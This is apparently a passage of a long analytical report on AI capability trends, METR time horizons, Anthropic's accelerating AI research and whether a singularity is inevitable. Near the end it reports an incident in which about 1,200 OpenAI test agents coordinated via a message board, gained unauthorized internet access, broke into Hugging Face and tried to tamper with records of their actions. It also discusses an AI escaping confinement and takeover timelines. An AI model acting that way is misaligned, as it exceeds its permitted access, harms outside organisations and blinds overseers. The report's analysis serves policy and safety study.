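According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people widely share the resulting chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR rejects that reading. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and that a computer can check most of the answers, which is untrue of most jobs. The timings also come from people who are new to each project and therefore slower than its regular staff. AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours.

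At first, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added longer tasks and found shorter doubling times for recent models. METR extended the tasks again in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

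| Estimate published | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17 times |
| November 2026 | recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Some forecasters who studied this trend closely underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February. The November result of a working week, or about 40 hours, is near the top of her range.

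The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, whereas a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks attracted more skilled people, because their times would understate the difficulty of those tasks. This possible bias remains untested.

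### Exponential growth or something faster?

In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The doubling time has since fallen by about half, so progress may have sped up once or may still be speeding up.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to early data and tested how well each forecast later data. Three of the four measures of AI ability, including the logarithm of the time horizon, showed clear acceleration. The best overall forecast used two separate straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allowed only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

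This evidence only weakly favours a single change of pace, because several continuously accelerating curves forecast individual measures nearly as well. Nagy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their records of older computers.

A single change of pace might also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. Companies could increase their spending on this method very quickly while it was a small part of their total spending. Once it is a large part, spending on it can grow only as fast as the whole budget, so the author expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, the doubling time was still well below seven months.

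The measure might distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore move from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could explain some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024, but not the later growth, which was above 30 minutes. The horizon doubled every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later with a horizon of 320 minutes.

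Even if time horizons followed a true hyperbola and became infinite at some date, a technological singularity would not have to follow. A model that could complete half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite horizon on METR's definition, though its ability would be finite. If such models are possible, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point before they arrive.

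### Capability indices and falling costs

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human working time altogether. It combines the results of many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Epoch AI also built a separate index for mathematics, which applies a similar method to single questions. On that index, a model's chance of answering correctly is

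P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a, the slope, measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, the chance rises to 73% for a model one unit better and 88% for a model two units better. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities to make them comparable with the main index, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

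This is the same kind of scale as Elo ratings in chess, so Felten's warning about exponentiating a scale applies. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, so claims that AI is improving exponentially or has stalled have no firm meaning. Even if he is right, we could still compare how fast models gained points on one index in two periods. But that comparison also fails if points become easier to gain higher up the scale.

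Costs can at least be measured in dollars. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. Kurzweil estimated in 2024 that computing per dollar doubles only about every sixteen months. Cheaper hardware therefore explains little of the fall, and most of it must come from more efficient models and price competition.

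The cost of matching an earlier AI result falls at very different rates for different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.2-fold fall on another. But the cost of developing the most advanced models has been rising steeply.

### Logarithmic returns to computing power

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves when developers train it with more computing power, usually along with more data and a larger network. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting text falls by a constant percentage, about 11%, for each tenfold increase in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls such increases the key to AI progress.

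In February 2025, Sam Altman put the idea more simply in *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", which is logarithmic growth in the strict sense.

Such returns produce steady progress only if resources grow exponentially. Suppose two companies each start with one unit of computing power and have four a year later. The first keeps quadrupling its computing power, so it gets a tenfold increase, and the same gain in intelligence, every 20 months. The second keeps adding three units a year, so its first tenfold increase takes 3 years, its second another 30, and its third another 300.

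AI companies have so far behaved like the first company. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. If its spending continued to quadruple every year, it would reach $10 trillion a year in 2030, about a third of current US output. This growth rate can't last long unless the economy also grows explosively.

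Revenue pays for part of the spending, and its growth has accelerated. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an 8-fold annual rate in early 2026. The total could accelerate this way even if no company's growth sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. This effect ends once Anthropic dominates the total.

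Better software can partly offset the slowdown in spending. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that training efficiency grows about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Multiplying the two, effective computing power grows about 7.8-fold a year. If the supply of chips stopped growing but software kept improving at the same rate, then under Altman's rule, intelligence would rise a little over half as fast as before. But software progress might also slow, because researchers need chips for their experiments.

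Under Altman's rule, intelligence would rise twice as fast only if effective computing power grew about 60-fold a year instead of 7.8-fold. Neither hardware nor spending is growing fast enough to provide that, so the speedup would have to come mostly from software.

### Anthropic's faster progress

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results.

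The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

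METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence is therefore stronger for the acceleration itself than for AI being its main cause.

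Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research have varied between documents. Its August risk report said that AI was making the research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an estimate of at least 1.5 in September's system card (the document that describes a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for this year.

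The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats "dramatic acceleration" as a threshold. The company reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic acceleration threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

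Cotra then worked out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Her calculation has three stages:

1. Progress depends on software and computing power. If computing power keeps its old growth rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses 2 to 3.
2. Software research needs both labour and chips for experiments. If both matter equally, doubling labour alone multiplies the output of research by only √2. Researchers' effective labour must therefore rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
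3. Faster research uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She suggests about 10 times by now.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But the result of the second stage depends heavily on how much labour is assumed to count. If it counted for only a third, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of its share of research spending, the same software progress would require a speed-up of 8 to 27 times even before the third stage. The calculation also assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, so it can't be used as evidence that AI did.

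### How much faster do researchers work?

Controlled trials show smaller gains than staff report, partly because they measure different things. In METR's first trial, published in July 2025, sixteen experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. That result is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) indicates that newer models do speed programmers up, but the later trial had become unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do randomly chosen tasks without AI, which left an unrepresentative set of people and tasks.

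In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The speed-up over working without AI could be much larger, because Opus 4.6 was already a strong assistant. But the study was a small pilot on one task whose result could be timed, and such tasks suit AI particularly well.

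Staff surveys cover a wider range of work but measure it less reliably. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A separate METR (2026) survey distinguished speed from value. If AI lets researchers produce a chart ten times faster, they may make many charts they would not otherwise have thought worth the time. They would then report a large gain in speed on those tasks, but the value of their work would rise much less.

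Researchers also do much besides coding. In a July analysis of how faster coding affects their total output, METR (2026) used the formula

U = (βg^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

U is the overall speed-up, β is the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI, and g is the speed-up in coding. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. METR didn't know the value of σ, so it tried a range. The table shows U for researchers who spent half their time coding before AI.

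| Speed-up in coding | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 | 51 |

When σ is 0, extra code is useless without more of the other work, so even instant coding could at most double researchers' output. When σ is 0.5, the limit is a fourfold increase. If Cotra's tenfold figure is right, either code is a good substitute for other research work or AI has begun to speed up that other work too.

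### Does AI assist researchers or replace them?

AI that assists researchers has very different consequences from AI that replaces them, because the condition for a runaway (r greater than 1) applies only once AI can do all of the research.

The strongest evidence that AI can produce original research comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade, so AI is not mostly finding counterexamples, which a computer could reach by searching.

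In the same autumn, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Fable 5.2 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

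These results are compatible because the two kinds of work differ. An open problem in mathematics is precisely stated, and someone has already decided that it is worth solving. One correct proof solves it, however many attempts failed first. A research report has no such test, and its author has to decide what matters. METR found a similar divide in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests of AI ability useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

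Designing such tests is part of AI research, so these failures bear directly on whether AI can replace the researchers, but they don't show that the gap will last. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI's work on freelance projects, from architecture to video, with the work of paid professionals. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 does at least as well as the professionals on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began. The judges assess whole projects, many of which have no answer that a computer could check, so AI is improving at this kind of work as well, although it still falls short of the professionals on most projects.

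Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from Anthropic's internal data on automation that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. Both projections depend on AI improving at choosing research directions as quickly as it has improved at tasks with clear answers.

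Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now considers it much more likely that AI will soon take over AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research, and more research produces better AI. The first link now seems much stronger to him. The second seems only slightly stronger, because a twofold acceleration rules out severe shortages of computing power for experiments so far, but not later ones.

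His account also answers the objection that AI may not have caused the acceleration. If research labour did not grow unusually fast, then each unit of research must have produced more progress than expected, which would strengthen the third link. This is a good point, but the gain might not last, because reinforcement learning may have provided a burst of easy improvements that researchers can make only once.

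### What did the 2026 declarations mean?

The business leaders who announced the singularity were mostly describing particular changes, and each change needs different evidence. Elon Musk made the least specific statement, writing on X in January 2026 that "We have entered the Singularity". He was replying to a technology founder who had done more personal coding over the Christmas holidays than in the previous ten years. This is an example of AI assisting a programmer, which trials of programmers' speed can test. But even a very large speed-up would not show that AI can improve itself without people.

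Altman's July announcement makes a stronger claim if he meant that technology can now improve itself. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he had written that "the takeoff has started", but he described the use of AI in AI research as only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", distinct from a system that updates its own code without human help. To support the stronger claim, a company would need to show that its progress kept accelerating while its human staff and supply of chips grew no faster than before. METR's report covers about one year of faster progress, which is too short to tell whether the pace is still rising or has settled at a new rate.

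The acceleration of science that Jack Clark described to the International Monetary Fund does not require AI to improve itself. The results in mathematics already support his claim in that field. Laboratory sciences would be a harder test, since cells take time to grow and patients take time to recover. If Clark is right, the number of confirmed discoveries in those fields should rise, not just the number of papers and untested ideas.

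Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, relied on business data such as the 50% rise in new sign-ups. That rise could reflect a boom in new companies, but it could also include businesses that switched from competitors, or ones that AI made easy to start but that earn very little. The productivity statistics that Nordhaus used in his tests would be better evidence of an economic singularity.

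## Is a singularity inevitable?

The acceleration of AI research may make a singularity more likely, but the argument's fifth step is that nothing will prevent one. "Inevitable" could mean very likely given what people will probably do, or certain whatever they do. Attempts at prevention would be pointless only if a singularity were inevitable in the second, stronger sense, which Vinge and Kurzweil both came close to defending.

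### Competition as an unstoppable force

Vinge wrote in 1993 that progress towards a singularity would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He expected competition to defeat any ban. He thought it would also favour more dangerous machines over safer ones, because built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable.

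Simple arithmetic supports Vinge's claim. If five companies could each build a self-improving AI, and each has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is 59%. With twenty companies, it is only 12%. But this assumes that the companies decide independently. If one government has authority over all of them, the outcome depends on a single decision. His claim therefore requires that no law or treaty could bind everyone able to build such an AI.

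Vinge still thought people had some influence. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which something small can set off, and wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". On this view, they can influence what kind of singularity happens but not whether it happens.

### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in *Wired* in April 2000 that people abandon some technologies. His essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", traced his unease to a meeting with Kurzweil. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. He also feared that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse these technologies, whereas a nuclear weapon requires rare materials. He wanted to limit research in the most dangerous areas, and cited as a precedent the United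 States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons.

Kurzweil defended Joy's view of what was technically possible. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that, by his estimate, a century of progress would take 25 years. But he rejected relinquishment. In "Promise and Peril", another essay from 2001, he argued that the same technologies could cure diseases and reduce poverty, and that banning whole fields would drive research underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He added that governments couldn't stop nanotechnology by cancelling a single project, because the field grew out of many separate efforts to make things smaller.

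Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, giving up a few especially dangerous applications, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. His position weakens the case for inevitability, because it implies that people can hold back one development while the rest of technology advances. Fully automated AI research might be narrow enough to give up in the same way.

A limit on automating AI research would be hard to define. AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and there is no obvious boundary between helping researchers and replacing them. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about such limits for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One said that the more concrete a limit is, the less it has to do with the danger it is supposed to prevent. Others thought enforcing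 one would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Kurzweil's fear of underground research is less convincing for the most advanced AI, because it is hard to hide a data centre that costs billions of dollars.

### Trends are not laws

Kurzweil's other reason for confidence is the trend of accelerating progress, which he calls a law. He wrote that progress would get out of people's control and that they would lose the "illusion" that they can stop it.

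In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper criticized reasoning that treats a trend as a law of nature. Unlike a law, which applies at all times and places, a trend continues only while the conditions that produce it continue. Popper wrote that a trend such as population growth could last for thousands of years and then change within a decade. World population growth did almost exactly this around 1970, soon after von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted their hyperbola to it.

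Popper's objection still leaves good grounds for extending a trend if a forecaster can identify the conditions behind it and show that they will probably last. Kurzweil explains the trend by arguing that better technology supplies better tools and attracts more money. But this mechanism requires customers to want more computing, investors to expect a profit, and governments to allow the work.

Moore's law shows how far a trend can depend on people's decisions. In the 1990s, the US chip industry began publishing a shared roadmap that set out what each part of the industry would have to achieve, and by when, to maintain the expected pace. Makers of chips, materials and equipment could then plan for the same dates, so the expectation that the trend would continue helped keep it going. Kurzweil mentions this explanation, quoting the IBM scientist Randy Isaac's description of Moore's law as "a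 set of industry expectations and goals", but he believes a deeper evolutionary process is at work.

He has a good argument for this. Computing power per dollar had been growing for decades before anyone published a roadmap, so a shared target can't explain that earlier growth. But it also depended on governments and businesses that wanted faster calculation and paid for it. Neither the roadmap nor the longer record is evidence that progress would continue if people decided to stop it.

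Popper also argued that nobody can predict history scientifically, because history depends on the growth of knowledge and nobody can know in advance what people will discover. This second argument is less effective against Kurzweil, because he forecasts how quickly computing will improve without needing to know which discoveries will improve it. Nagy and colleagues found that such forecasts work reasonably well for some years ahead.

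### How certain can a five-step argument be?

Suppose each of the argument's five steps is 80% likely, given the steps before it. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, someone would have to be about 99% sure of each step. The evidence for the second step (that the curve continues) and the fourth (the runaway) is far too weak to justify that much confidence.

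This method can also make a conclusion look too unlikely. People hesitate to assign probabilities close to 100%, so dividing any argument into more steps tends to lower the final figure. The 33% is also only the chance that this particular argument works. Good's reasoning starts at the third step, and if each of the last three steps is 80% likely without the first two, the chance that all three are true is 51%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that someone can find every step convincing and still have no reason to call the conclusion inevitable.

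### Chalmers's defeaters

Chalmers dealt with this problem by arguing that superintelligence will come unless there are "defeaters", meaning anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create more intelligent systems. Defeaters could include a disaster such as a nuclear war, a lack of motivation to build such systems, or deliberate prevention.

The condition does not make his argument empty, because not every obstacle counts as a defeater. A defeater is something that keeps anyone from using an ability that exists. If improvements became too hard to find, machines would lack the ability to create much better successors, and one of his premises would be false.

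Machines could also lack the motivation to build more intelligent successors. An AI more intelligent than people might decide that such a successor would threaten its interests, or its designers might have made it unwilling to build one. Chalmers considered the reply that a single AI with a strong desire to create a successor would be enough to start the process. He agreed that this might be true if that AI came first, but if other advanced systems already existed, they might be able to stop it.

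Chalmers regarded motives as the most serious obstacle to a singularity, so his conclusion allows that people could deliberately prevent one from ever happening. Extending his argument to inevitability requires showing that no defeater will occur, which again raises Vinge's claim about competition.

### Have societies held technologies back?

Contrary to Vinge, Modis holds that societies restrain trends that threaten to grow out of control. Past attempts at restraint give some support to both views.

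| Technology | Attempt at restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | National bans, mostly after news of Dolly the sheep in 1997 | No confirmed birth of a cloned person |
| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Countries have phased out about 99% of them |
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nine countries have them; President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s |
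| Biological weapons | Convention of 1972 | Most countries complied, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Bombing from the air | Five-year ban agreed at The Hague, 1899 | Several great powers refused to renew it, and bombing became a normal part of war |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | United Nations climate convention, 1992 | Annual emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% |

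Restraint worked best where breaking the rules brought little advantage or a substitute was available. Cloning a person would not help a country win a war, and manufacturers found replacements for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Advanced AI is more like aircraft and fossil fuels, which gave large and immediate benefits to whoever used them. This similarity supports Vinge's argument.

The Soviet programme is also a reason for caution about Joy's precedent. The United States did give up its biological weapons, but the treaty that followed had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, one of its main parties, cheated on a large scale.

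Sometimes a trend ends because people lose interest in continuing it. The yield of the most powerful nuclear bomb rose from about 25 kilotons in 1945 to 50 megatons in 1961, an increase of about 2,000 times in 16 years. Nobody has tested a larger one since, which could not have been predicted from the trend up to 1961. Treaties played a part, but bombs of that size also had little military use once missiles became accurate.

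AI is easier to control than germs in one respect, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing tools to verify agreements on the pace of AI, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. Controlling AI through chips would become harder if better software reduced the number needed to train a dangerous model.

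### Choices open in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories agree with Vinge about the pressure of competition, but they think coordination might solve this problem. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

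That pressure can undermine voluntary promises. In February, for example, Anthropic withdrew its commitments to pause unilaterally. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for a more moderate pace after AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

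Meanwhile, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, Chan and colleagues report. The withdrawn commitments are evidence that a company will struggle to keep a promise its rivals have not made, but much weaker evidence that a rule binding on all the companies would fail.

Congress has begun to consider such rules. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and reported that senators expected none of them to advance. By December there were three more detailed proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government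 power to block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft and the only one with support from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also allow the government to require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and a specified level of human oversight.

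The last of these powers could in effect ban fully automated AI research, so the SAFE AI Act addresses runaway progress most directly. Hashim and colleagues consider its timetable the biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time.

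None of the three bills is law, and none would stop a developer in another country. However, political resistance to slowing down may be weaker than Vinge assumed. In the five national polls Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending on the wording. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

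### What AI researchers expect

The best-known survey on an intelligence explosion, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), appeared in a journal in 2018, but its answers date from May and June 2016. It received responses from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, or 21% of those contacted. Surveys in 2022 and 2023 repeated the questions. The 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents, about 300 of whom answered each question on an explosion.

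In one question, respondents rated the chance that this argument is broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Other questions concern the period after high-level machine intelligence, defined in the surveys as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

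| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence | 10% | 10% | 10% |
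| The same, within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Respondents disagreed more widely than the medians suggest. In 2016, 29% gave the argument a chance above 60% of being correct, 21% put it at about even, and 50% gave it a chance of 40% or less. They were asked only what the feedback *could* do once AI had taken over nearly all research, and even then the typical respondent was undecided. These answers suggest that the field did not regard an explosion as inevitable.

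These answers are weak evidence about whether an explosion will happen, because they depend heavily on wording. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked nearly the same question about every *occupation*, they gave a date of 2116.

Researchers have also underestimated recent progress. The 2023 respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but it took about three. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best AI would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed, though a commenter noted that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems.

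Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only 2 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

Company researchers had watched earlier objections fail and thought academics were out of touch. Sceptics replied that companies attract believers and have to impress investors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and many came through recommendations, so the numbers do not represent the field. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth, a weaker condition than hyperbolic growth.

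### The link to catastrophic risk

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge, however, thought that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also doubted that people could confine it. A machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would have years of subjective time to devise helpful advice that would also let it escape.

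Speed makes this problem harder even if the machine is not hostile. If AI progress became ten times faster, developers would make as much progress during a three-month safety test as they now make in two and a half years. Chan and colleagues add that people would become less involved in research and might lose the expertise needed to find mistakes. An AI with harmful goals could then pass them on to the systems it helped to build.

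Faster AI could also help with safety research, but protection won't always keep up with the danger. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of software. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

However, AI could cause a catastrophe without runaway self-improvement. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another. The agents set up a message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. At the time, people still ran AI research and progress was far from vertical. Governments or criminals could also use AI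 to do great harm without any system improving itself.

The case for prevention therefore doesn't depend on accepting all five steps of the argument, and believing the fifth can make prevention harder. A government that is certain its rivals will build a dangerous system has a reason to build one first, which gives its rivals the same reason. People can help bring about what they expect, as with the chip industry's roadmap. Certainty that a singularity is impossible could be just as harmful, because nobody would prepare for one.

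People can expect very fast progress without treating it as unavoidable. Paul Christiano, who defended faster-than-exponential growth against Felten, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano is calling for a pause until alignment and security are much better.
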